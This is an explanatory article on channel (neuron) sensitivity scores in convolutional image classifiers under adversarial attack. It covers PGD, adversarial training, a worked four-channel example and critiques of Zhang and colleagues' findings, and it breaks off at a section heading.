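# Neuron and channel sensitivity scores under adversarial perturbation in image classifiers

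## Channels, adversarial images and the two kinds of network

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which process the picture through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many channels, and each channel responds to one kind of visual pattern. Someone who knows the network can make it mislabel a picture by altering the picture so slightly that a person hardly notices. The alteration changes the output of some channels very little and others a lot. A channel sensitivity score (many papers write "neuron sensitivity") measures the size of this change in a single channel. Researchers use these scores to look for the channels responsible for the wrong label, and to compare ordinary networks with networks trained on altered pictures.

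### From a picture to an answer

A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values under the window and adds up the products. These sums form a grid called a feature map, and each filter's feature map is one channel. "Neuron" often means the same thing. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), for example, defines a neuron's output as one channel of its layer's feature map. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, usually follows the filter. It replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The resulting activation is, roughly, high where the channel's pattern appears in the image and zero where it doesn't.

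Each grid, or feature map, has to become a single number at the end of the network. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling, which averages each feature map and passes the averages straight to the classification step. A channel's average is its pooled activation. Averaging discards the location of the pattern, so the pooled activation changes little if a cat moves slightly to the left.

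ResNet-18, a common network of modest size, works this way. As Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, describe it, the network averages every channel of its penultimate layer (the last one before the final step; it has 512 channels) and a linear layer turns the averages into one score per class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wrote out the arithmetic. If $F_k$ is the pooled activation of channel $k$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, then the score of class $c$ is

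$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k .$$

They left out the bias, a constant that a network may add to each class score, because it hardly affected their results. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

The margin is the score of the true class minus the score of its strongest rival. A positive margin means a correct answer. Since both scores are weighted sums of the same pooled activations, the margin is one too:

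$$\text{margin} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{true}} - w_k^{\text{rival}}\right) F_k .$$

In the penultimate layer, a channel's contribution to the difference between two class scores is its pooled activation multiplied by the difference between its weights for those classes. This calculation doesn't work for channels in earlier layers, because later filters and ReLUs mix their outputs before the network computes the scores.

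### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is an image that someone has changed within a small limit so that the classifier gets it wrong. The limit is called epsilon. In most of the experiments on channels it caps the change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an epsilon of 8/255 lets a pixel with value 100 end up anywhere between 92 and 108. (Some studies cap the overall size of the change instead.)

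How much damage an attack does depends heavily on epsilon. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on a mixture of clean images and images attacked at several strengths. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, the network correctly classified 92.08% of unaltered test images, 80.44% at an epsilon of 2/255, 66.69% at 4/255 and 43.45% at 8/255. Robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore meaningless without its epsilon, and so is a channel's sensitivity.

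The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update rule as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the network with weights $\theta$ does on image $x$ with true label $y$. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, then moves the pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than epsilon back to the limit. The attacker then repeats the step from the new image. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of size 2 with an epsilon of 8, starting from a random point inside the limit. Seven steps of 2 could move a pixel 14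 away from where it began, so the projection is needed to keep it within the limit.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the most harmful image, so the case for trusting it is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found many different end points with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The attack's strength still depends on the number of steps. One of their networks kept 56.1% accuracy against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

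### What adversarial training gains and costs

A standard network has trained on unaltered images only. An adversarially trained network has trained on adversarial images, which the training program makes afresh as it goes along. Mądry and colleagues put the aim in one expression:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the allowed change $\delta$ to each image that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. At each step, the program attacks a batch of images with PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the result.

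When the same researchers trained a network with a weak, single-step attack at a large epsilon, it learned to handle the narrow set of images that attack produced but had no robustness to PGD. Network size also mattered, as some small networks that could learn the task from clean images gave every image the same label under PGD training.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255, it lists a standard WideResNet-28-10 (a wider relative of ResNet-18) at 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture gets 92.16% and 67.73%, a gain of nearly 68 points in robust accuracy and a loss of 2.6 points in clean accuracy. But the second network also trained on 20 million additional synthetic images, and the loss would look larger against a better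 standard network.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared each robust network on the leaderboard with a standard network of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at the milder 4/255. About half of the architecture matches were approximate, but the exact matches alone gave a similar gap on CIFAR-10.

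The leaderboard's top network reaches 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They estimated that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. From a range of smaller runs, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power was used. People did about as well in their small study because some of the attacked images no longer looked like their labels, so 100% is probably the wrong target at this epsilon.

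Robust accuracies also tend to fall when someone finds a better attack. MeanSparse, a variant of the top network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench now ranks it at 73.10% because an attack tailored to its unusual component lowered its accuracy further. A channel that looks stable under one attack may likewise prove unstable under another.

### Features that a small change can overturn

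Why should a network that is right on 95% of ordinary images be so easy to fool? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that it relies on patterns which really do predict the class but which a tiny change can reverse. A feature, in their definition, is any function that turns an image into a number. Take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale the feature $f$ so that its average is zero and its variance one. The feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, meaning that on average it points to the right class. It is robust if

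$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

for some positive $\gamma$, that is, if it still points the right way after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed change for every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Standard training rewards accuracy on clean images and nothing else, so it has no reason to avoid such features.

In their main experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. When the new classes were random, a fresh network trained on this set got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. When the new class followed a fixed rule (for example, every cat becomes a dog), it got 43.7% right.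 The second result is stronger evidence, because under a fixed rule the visible content of each picture points consistently to the wrong class, so anything the network learned from that content would lower its test accuracy.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-label version on medical images. On PathMNIST, one of their five datasets, a network that could learn only from non-robust features reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. A standard network reached 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. On blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images, the adversarially trained network did better, with 45.78% compared with 24.89% for the standard network.

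*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these non-robust patterns should be called features, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial images that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than predictive patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes. Their experiments show that useful non-robust features exist, but not how many adversarial images depend on them.

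Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of the penultimate layer as the network's features. In a network like ResNet-18, those are the pooled channel activations, so each channel can be tested for robustness to attack. Yan and colleagues reason that because a prediction combines information from many channels, abnormal activation in certain channels may be enough to make it wrong. A designer who knew which channels were responsible could suppress them. Zhang and colleagues start from the expectation that a robust network should represent an image and its adversarial version similarly in its hidden layers.

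The size of a channel's shift under attack does not determine whether the channel is non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Its output can drop sharply and still point to the right class, or change only slightly and point to the wrong one.

### A network with four channels

Suppose the penultimate layer of a very small network has four channels, each with a feature map of two positions. An attacker alters an image, and the activations change as follows. Each weight in the table is the weight for the true class minus the weight for its strongest rival.

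| Channel | Clean map | Adversarial map | Pooled activation, clean to adversarial | Weight | Contribution to margin, clean to adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4) | (3, 3) | 4 to 3 | +1 | 4 to 3 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 to 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.1 to 0.6 | −6 | −0.6 to −3.6 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (2.2, 2.2) | 1 to 2.2 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

On the clean image the margin is 4 + 0.5 − 0.6 + 0 = 3.9, and the network answers correctly. On the adversarial image it is 3 + 0.5 − 3.6 + 0 = −0.1, so the rival class has the higher score and the network answers incorrectly.

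Channel 3 accounts for 3.0 of the 4.0 points that the margin loses, and channel 1 for the other 1.0. Neither shift alone would have caused the error, since the margin would still have been 0.9 if only channel 3 had changed and 2.9 if only channel 1 had. It is therefore a little misleading to speak of a single channel as the cause, even in a network this small. Channel 2's pattern moves from one position to the other, but its output after pooling stays the same. Channel 4's output more than doubles, but this doesn't affect the margin because the channel has equal weights for the true class and the rival.

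### What a score has to settle

The sensitivity ranking of these four channels depends on how one measures change. Channel 1 changes more than channel 3 in absolute terms, but channel 3 changes far more relative to its output on the clean image, which was close to zero. Absolute change favours channels whose outputs are usually high, while relative change can make a trivial shift look large when the clean output is near zero. The ranking also depends on whether one compares the maps or their averages, because channel 2 changes at both positions but its average stays the same.

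Real measurements cover thousands of images, and averaging over them can hide a channel that stays stable on most images but shifts sharply on a few. A worst-case score would reveal such a channel. However, nobody can test every allowed change to an image, so the largest shift an attack finds is only a lower bound on the largest possible shift.

Sensitivity scores also depend on what the attack targets. Standard PGD raises the loss of the whole network, so it changes a channel only as far as that helps raise the loss or happens as a side effect. Channel 4 changes here even though its change doesn't help raise the loss. A channel that stays still may have been of no use to this attack, and an attack aimed at that channel might move it easily. Scores from standard PGD therefore describe how channels change when the network fails. Measuring how far a channel can be pushed requires an attack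 aimed at it.

Channel 4 has the largest shift in pooled activation of the four channels but no influence on the margin, so a score based only on the shift will rank a harmless channel first. A score that includes a channel's effect on the output requires the final weights for the penultimate layer, and either gradients or an experiment that changes the channel and measures the output for earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues chose the simpler kind of score. Their neuron sensitivity averages the plain change in activation over images, using attacks on the whole network, and omits the effect on the output.

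## Neuron sensitivity: how much each channel's output changes

To score a channel, Zhang and colleagues run the network on a clean image and on its adversarial version, then compare the channel's two feature maps position by position. They average the absolute differences over all positions and all images. For channel $m$ of layer $l$, and $N$ pairs of a clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$, the neuron sensitivity is

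$$\sigma_{l,m} = \frac{1}{N P_l}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \left\lVert F_{l,m}(x') - F_{l,m}(x)\right\rVert_1 .$$

Here $F_{l,m}(x)$ is the channel's feature map for image $x$, $P_l$ is the number of positions in each of the layer's maps, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute values. An early version of the paper left out the division by the number of positions, but *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) includes it. The division doesn't affect rankings within a layer, where all maps have the same size, but it greatly affects comparisons between layers. In VGG-16, a 32-by-32-pixel image gives maps of 1,024 positions in the first layer and 4 in the last convolutional layer. Without the division, the same shift at every position would score 256 times as high in the first layer.

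In the four-channel example, channel 1 falls from 4 to 3 at both positions, so its sensitivity is 1.0. Channel 2 goes from (2, 0) to (0, 2), a change of 2 at each position, so its sensitivity is 2.0. Channel 3 scores 0.5 and channel 4 scores 1.2. The order from most to least sensitive is 2, 4, 1, 3. Channel 3 accounts for most of the error but ranks last, below two channels that contribute nothing to it.

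Channel 2 comes first because the formula compares the maps before pooling. A neuron sensitivity function in MindSpore (2023), Huawei's machine-learning library, averages each map over its positions before taking the difference. On the example it gives 1.0, 0, 0.5 and 1.2, so channel 2 drops from first to last. The function also sums the differences over images instead of averaging them, so testing twice as many images doubles the scores. Anyone comparing published sensitivities would need to know which calculation produced them.

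Which version is better depends on the layer. Just before global average pooling, it doesn't matter if a pattern moves sideways. In an earlier layer, the same movement could matter because the next filter processes the map position by position. This problem doesn't arise at the end of VGG-16 for images as small as those in CIFAR-10, because five rounds of pooling reduce each map to a single position.

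(The score that *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) calls neuron sensitivity is a different quantity, the smallest change to a neuron's output that would alter the classification.)

### Lower scores after adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues used the score to compare two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, one standard and one adversarially trained. Under PGD with an epsilon of 8/255, the standard network had an accuracy of 0.1% and the adversarially trained one 37.2%. They then ranked the channels in each layer by sensitivity. The adversarially trained network had lower scores throughout the ranking, in layers from the first convolutional layer to the last, and the gap was widest among the most sensitive 10% of channels. Inception-V3 and ResNet-18 networks showed the same pattern.

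They concluded that adversarial training makes a network robust by making its channels insensitive. The scores clearly fall, and if they hadn't, that would have been strong evidence against the sensitivity score. But the plots compare channels by rank, and the tenth most sensitive channel of one network has no particular connection with the tenth most sensitive channel of another, which may respond to a different pattern. So the plots don't show whether training made the fragile channels less sensitive or produced a new set of channels with lower scores. Absolute scores also depend on the general scale of a network's outputs, which can differ between two networks for reasons unrelated to robustness.

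The gap would be widest in the top 10% of channels even if training reduced every channel's score by the same proportion. For example, if three channels score 10, 2 and 1 in the standard network and training halves every score, the gaps are 5, 1 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues took the wide gap in the top 10% as a sign that those channels have a special role, but showing that they changed more than the others would require comparing the proportional reductions.

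An early version of the paper also tested ordinary disturbances such as fog. On foggy images, the adversarially trained VGG-16 had higher sensitivity than the standard one in most layers. The paper reports accuracy of 33.64% for the standard network and 55.64% for the adversarially trained one, and cites this as further confirmation that sensitivity indicates robustness. As printed, the figures suggest the opposite, since the more sensitive network was also more accurate. Perhaps the two numbers were swapped or are error rates, in which case they would support the claim. Either way, a network's channels can be steady under PGD and unsteady in fog, so a sensitivity score describes the network only under the disturbance used to measure it.

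Comparing several defences tests the score more strictly than comparing one robust network with one fragile one. Guo and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original one, included neuron sensitivity among 23 measures of robustness. They averaged it over each layer of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. They found that, in most cases, networks with higher accuracy under attack also did better on the measures of internal structure, a group that includes neuron sensitivity.

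One exception in the paper is TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. The paper ranks it high on adversarial accuracy but calls it "not strong enough" on neuron sensitivity. This is weak evidence that a robust network can have unstable channels, because TRADES was only moderately robust in the paper's own results, so its sensitivity score would not be expected to stand out. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, it scored 36.7%, compared with 35.1% for ordinary PGD training and 55.5% for the best defence. On ImageNet it scored 4.4%, below ordinary PGD training at 5.5%.

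### Sensitive channels and important channels

A channel can shift a great deal without affecting the answer, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the sensitive channels were also the ones that produced the wrong prediction. They used targeted attacks, which try to make the network give one particular wrong class. In the penultimate layer, they took a channel's importance for an adversarial image to be its activation multiplied by its weight for the predicted class:

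$$\varphi_m = F_m(x') \cdot w_m^{y} ,$$

where $y$ is the class the network now predicts. To go from single images to a set of images, they let each image vote. In the early version, an image gave 20 votes to its most important channel, 19 to the next, and so on down to 1.

They then compared the importance and sensitivity rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, with a mean of 0.428.

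The correlation of 0.428 is real but moderate, so one ranking accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other (0.428² ≈ 0.18). Some of the correlation probably comes from how the two quantities are defined. A channel whose outputs are usually large will tend to have both large absolute shifts and a large product of activation and weight, so the two rankings would agree to some extent even if the attack changed every channel's output by the same percentage. The correlation also covers only the penultimate layer, where importance is easy to calculate.

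In the four-channel example, the rankings by importance and sensitivity differ widely. A channel's support for the rival class over the true class is its contribution to the margin with the sign reversed. On the adversarial image, this support is −3 for channel 1, −0.5 for channel 2, 3.6 for channel 3 and 0 for channel 4. The ranking by importance is 3, 4, 2, 1 and the ranking by sensitivity is 2, 4, 1, 3, with a Spearman correlation of −0.4 between them. The channels are invented, so the example is not evidence about VGG-16, but the definition of sensitivity allows such a result.

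Zhang and colleagues also gave a second measure of agreement, based on the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of edits that turns one list into another, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one item. For lists $a$ and $b$ at distance $d$, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{|a| + |b|} .$$

The paper reports a similarity of 0.46, which is impossible under its printed formula. At most $n$ replacements turn one list of $n$ items into another, so $d$ is never more than $n$ and the similarity is never less than $1 - n/2n = 0.5$. The paper may have used software that counts a replacement as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, which lets the similarity fall as low as 0. In that case, 0.46 would mean that the longest sequence of channels appearing in the same order in both lists, with gaps allowed, covers 46% of their length. Because this explanation is unconfirmed, the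 Spearman figures are more reliable.

The early version also includes pictures of ImageNet images, outlining the regions to which the three most sensitive and the three least sensitive channels of VGG-16's last pooling layer responded. After the attack, the sensitive channels responded to background and other meaningless regions, while the insensitive ones responded to almost the same regions as before. The result for the insensitive channels is close to true by definition, since a channel gets a low score precisely when its map hardly changes. The shift in the sensitive channels is a little more informative, because their maps could also have changed by growing stronger in the right place.

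### The same channels in early layers, different ones at the end

If different attacks disturb the same channels, a designer might be able to protect a fixed list of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked the standard VGG-16 once for each of the ten CIFAR-10 target classes and identified the most sensitive 10% of channels in each layer for each target. They concluded that these sets are very similar in the early layers but differ widely in the late ones. They suggest that early layers detect edges and textures, which all classes share, whereas late layers detect patterns specific to particular classes.

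The early version printed the lists of channels for several layers, and it is possible to count how many channels appear in all ten.

| Convolutional layer | Channels in layer | Channels in each list | Channels in all ten lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 128 | 12 | 9 |
| 7 | 256 | 25 | 11 |
| 11 | 512 | about 50 | 49 |
| 13 | 512 | about 50 | 0 |

All ten attacks disturb the same six channels most in the first layer, but in the thirteenth layer no channel is among the most disturbed for every attack. The lists of most disturbed channels for the first two classes share ten channels out of fifty, about twice as many as expected by chance.

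The eleventh layer doesn't fit the account. It is near the end of the network, yet its ten lists are almost identical. Each has the same 49 channels, followed by one that differs for almost every class. This would happen if only about 49 channels in the layer responded noticeably to anything, because a ranking always has a top 10%, even when most of the channels below it are silent. The overlap would then reflect how few channels were active, and would be little evidence of whether the attacks exploit a common weakness.

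The score can be checked in the final layer, which has one output per class, so the correct result is known in advance. An attack aimed at a given class should raise that class's output more than it changes any other, and for all ten target classes, that output was the most sensitive.

The thirteenth layer is harder to defend. A list of its sensitive channels compiled from attacks on one class would miss most of the channels that matter for another, and an attacker can choose the target. Averaging over many attacks gives a single list, but some channels on it will be harmless in any given attack.

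### Turning the sensitive channels down

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether sensitive channels cause errors, which correlations can't show. They multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of channels by a coefficient and measured accuracy as they lowered the coefficient from 1. The standard VGG-16 was slightly more robust at 0.95, but near 0.7 its accuracy collapsed on both clean and adversarial images. The early version of the paper put the best coefficient at about 0.85 and reported that clean accuracy fell steeply as the coefficient was lowered to that value, so the best coefficient seems to depend on details of the set-up.

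The authors infer that the sensitive channels also carry information the network needs for clean images. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' argument that non-robust features can be useful, but output size may be a simpler explanation. Because the score measures absolute change, the top 10% will include many channels with large outputs, and cutting those outputs by 30% may severely reduce the network's accuracy whether or not an attack disturbs them. Applying the same cut to randomly chosen channels, or better still to channels with equally large outputs, would help separate these explanations.

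In the four-channel network, multiplying channel 2, the most sensitive, by 0.95 lowers the adversarial margin from −0.1 to −0.125, because that channel supports the true class. The same 5% cut to channel 3, the least sensitive, changes its contribution from −3.6 to −3.42 and raises the margin to 0.08, which restores the right answer. If turning down the most sensitive 10% of channels in a real network makes it slightly more robust, this therefore suggests that the group contains more channels that oppose the true class, like channel 3, than channels that support it, like channel 2, but not that every channel in the group is harmful.

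### Training the sensitive channels to stay still

A more informative intervention keeps the channels at full strength and trains them to change less. Zhang and colleagues call this Sensitive Neurons Stabilizing. They add a penalty to the adversarial training loss:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, x', y) + \lambda \sum_{l \in S} \; \sum_{m \in \Omega_l} \left\lVert F_{l,m}(x) - F_{l,m}(x')\right\rVert_1 .$$

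$S$ is the set of layers the penalty covers, $\Omega_l$ is the set of sensitive channels in layer $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner term is the difference that the sensitivity score averages. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the early version set $\lambda$ to 5 and applied the penalty to convolutional layers 8 to 13, the combination that had given the most robust network.

The method is a modest defence, but it also tests the score. If neuron sensitivity identifies the channels that matter, penalising high-scoring channels should help more than penalising others. The robust accuracy results were as follows.

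| Channels under the penalty | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain adversarial training) | 37.4% |
| Sensitive channels | 39.6% |
| All channels | 37.9% |
| Randomly chosen channels | 35.5% |

Stabilising the sensitive channels gained 2.2 points over plain adversarial training, while stabilising random ones lost 1.9. Penalising all channels gained only 0.5 points, as one might expect if stabilising the insensitive channels does harm that nearly cancels the benefit from the sensitive ones. The paper's explanation for this harm is that insensitive channels add meaningless gradients, which push the weights in directions that don't help.

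These differences are small, and only the result for random channels has a reported spread (±0.3 points). If the other results vary about as much from run to run, the differences between penalizing sensitive, random and no channels are too large to be noise, but the 0.5 points for all channels might be noise. Penalty strength alone doesn't seem to explain the results. Sensitive channels have larger differences to reduce, so the penalty on them is stronger, but the weaker penalty on random channels should then have had little effect, and it made the network noticeably worse.

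Two further results in the early version support the ranking. In ordinary training on clean images, penalizing sensitive channels gave 16.95% robust accuracy under PGD and penalizing all channels gave 9.27%, compared with 0.00% for the standard network. This advantage is much larger than in the main experiment, but the attack used only ten steps, and a longer one might reduce both figures. In adversarial training, penalizing sensitive channels raised robust accuracy from 46.04% to 48.47% on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, and from 26.44% to 28.53% on a 200-class part of ImageNet with AlexNet, a smaller network. The levels differ from those in the revised paper, but the gain is again a little over two points.

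Applying the penalty to hidden layers also seems to matter. Adversarial logit pairing instead penalizes differences between the class scores for the clean and adversarial images. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, it reached 44.76% accuracy under PGD, slightly less than plain adversarial training.

This procedure selects the sensitive channels from the standard network at the start of training and never updates the list. Channels that were stable at first may become weak points later, and the penalty would not apply to them. Updating the list might therefore yield more than the observed gain of about two points. The experiment shows only that choosing channels by sensitivity beats choosing them at random. It doesn't compare sensitivity with other criteria, such as the largest clean outputs or the largest weights.

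### The sensitivity ratio

Absolute sensitivity is awkward for following an error through the network, because layers differ in the size of their outputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a sensitivity ratio, which divides the change by the size of the clean output. For a single pair of images it is

$$r_{l,m} = \frac{\left\lVert F_{l,m}(x) - F_{l,m}(x')\right\rVert_1}{\left\lVert F_{l,m}(x)\right\rVert_1} .$$

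In the example, channel 1's output changes by a total of 2 from a clean total of 8, a ratio of 0.25. The ratios for channels 2, 3 and 4 are 2.0, 5.0 and 1.2. Channel 3, which causes most of the damage, now ranks first.

The agreement is partly luck. If channel 3 had equal weights for the true class and the rival, it would do no damage, but its ratio would still be 5.0. The ratio is also undefined for any channel that outputs zero on the clean image. Many outputs are zero after a ReLU, so anyone using the ratio has to decide how to handle these channels.

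Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio layer by layer and found that it grew with depth. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) had already described how a network "progressively" amplifies a small perturbation until the prediction is wrong. That paper studied denoisers, programs that try to clean an attacked image before it reaches the classifier. A denoiser can remove most of the noise from the pixels and still fail, because the network amplifies what remains. The paper proposed training the denoiser on the difference between the classifier's internal activations for the clean image and for the denoised one. That difference is a sum of absolute values, as in neuron sensitivity, but over a whole layer.

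We should expect some relative growth in the change whenever an attack succeeds. At an epsilon of 8/255, no pixel moves by more than about 3% of its range, but by the last layer the change has to be large enough to give another class the highest score. It is more interesting to find where in the network the growth happens.

### Whether ReLU layers amplify the error

Zhang and colleagues attributed part of the growth to the ReLU layers, because the ratio was higher after them. If this were right, it would be a useful finding, since a designer could replace the ReLU with something gentler. But a ReLU can never enlarge an absolute difference. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

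$$\left|\max(a,0) - \max(b,0)\right| \le |a - b| .$$

When both numbers are positive, the ReLU leaves them unchanged, so their difference stays the same. When both are negative, it sets both to zero and the difference vanishes. When one is positive and the other negative, it raises the negative one to zero and the difference shrinks. The difference never grows at any position of any map, so its average over positions and images can't grow either. A channel's neuron sensitivity is therefore never higher just after a ReLU than just before it.

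The ReLU can still raise the ratio, because it also reduces the denominator. Suppose a channel's map before the ReLU is (−3, 1) on the clean image and (−3, 2) on the adversarial one. The total change is 1 and the sum of absolute values on the clean image is 4, so the ratio is 0.25. After the ReLU, the maps are (0, 1) and (0, 2). The total change is still 1, but the clean sum has fallen to 1, so the ratio has quadrupled to 1.0.

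The ReLU can also lower the ratio. If the adversarial map before the ReLU is (−1, 1.5) instead, the total change is 2.5 and the ratio is 0.625. The ReLU sets the first position to zero in both maps, so the total change falls to 0.5, the clean total to 1 and the ratio to 0.5. In general, the ratio rises when the ReLU removes a larger share of the clean output than of the shift.

This is likely in channels that are negative at most positions, as a channel that detects a rare pattern would be. Suppose the values before the ReLU follow a bell curve centred one standard deviation below zero, and an attack adds the same tiny amount to each. About 16% of the values are positive, so 16% of the total shift remains after the ReLU. Only about 7% of the total size remains, because most of it was in the negative values. The ratio therefore rises by a factor of about 2.2, although no value shifted further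 than before. If the bell curve were centred on zero, half of the shift and half of the size would remain, and the ratio would stay the same. A rise in the ratio at ReLU layers may therefore mainly mean that many of the channels respond rarely.

A second possible source of the jump is batch normalisation, which many networks apply between a convolution and its ReLU. After training, it subtracts a fixed mean from each channel's output, divides by a fixed standard deviation, multiplies by one learned number and adds another. Subtracting a constant does not change the difference between a clean and an adversarial output, but it can greatly change the size of the clean output. Dividing by a standard deviation below 1 enlarges the difference.

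Suppose a convolution gives the clean map (10, 12) and the adversarial map (10.5, 12.5), and batch normalisation subtracts 11 and divides by 1.

| Reading taken | Clean map | Adversarial map | Total change | Clean total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the convolution | (10, 12) | (10.5, 12.5) | 1 | 22 | 0.045 |
| After batch normalisation | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| After the ReLU | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

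Batch normalisation caused the elevenfold growth in the ratio, while the ReLU halved the change and left the ratio as it was. Someone who measured only after the convolution and after the ReLU might well blame the ReLU for the growth. If the standard deviation had been 0.25 instead of 1, batch normalisation would have multiplied the total change by four, and the absolute sensitivity would also have been higher after the ReLU than after the convolution.

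It is unclear whether this applies to the VGG-16 in the paper, because Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their network used batch normalisation. The standard VGG code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can build the network with or without it. When included, it sits between the convolution and the ReLU. A CIFAR-10 example in Apache SINGA, another library, uses the same order. If their network had no batch normalisation, a ReLU could raise the ratio only by shrinking the denominator; otherwise, the normalisation may have caused some or all of the jump. Measuring the change and the clean size separately, immediately before and after each ReLU, would show which explanation is right.

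The absolute growth has to come from steps that can enlarge a difference, most likely the convolutions. Each filter in VGG-16 covers a 3 × 3 window, and in the second layer it reads 64 channels, so it adds up 576 weighted inputs. If each weight has a size of 0.1 and each input shifts by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by 576 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.576, nearly 58 times the shift of any single input. Gradient-based attacks search for changes that add up in this way, while the changes in random noise largely cancel.

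Pooling can also raise the score. VGG-16 uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block. If a block goes from (0, 0, 0, 5) to (0, 0, 0, 6), the average change over its four positions is 0.25. After pooling, only the change from 5 to 6 remains, so the average change is 1. The channel's neuron sensitivity quadruples because the average no longer includes the three positions that didn't change.

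## Feature vulnerability: averaging the change over a whole network

Neuron sensitivity gives every channel its own number, which makes it awkward for comparing one network with another. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, averaged the change into a single number per network and then trained networks to lower it. They define the vulnerability of feature $k$ in layer $l$ as the expected absolute difference between its value on a clean image, $z_{lk}$, and its value on the adversarial version, $\tilde z_{lk}$:

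$$v_{lk} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert z_{lk} - \tilde z_{lk}\right\rVert .$$

For the whole network, they average over the $N_l$ features of each layer and then over the $L-2$ hidden layers:

$$V = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-2}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l} v_{lk} .$$

For a single channel, feature vulnerability is almost the same as neuron sensitivity. The printed formula doesn't divide by the number of positions in a feature map, but if each position counts as a separate feature, the layer averages are identical. In the four-channel example, the sensitivities are 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2, so the average is 1.175.

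Every layer has equal weight in $V$, however many channels it has, so in VGG-16 a channel in the first layer (64 channels) counts eight times as much as one in the last convolutional layer (512 channels). The average also ignores the direction of each change. If channel 1 in the example had risen from 4 to 5 instead of falling to 3, the average would still be 1.175, but the adversarial margin would be 1.9 and the classification would be correct.

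### Is distortion the leading cause?

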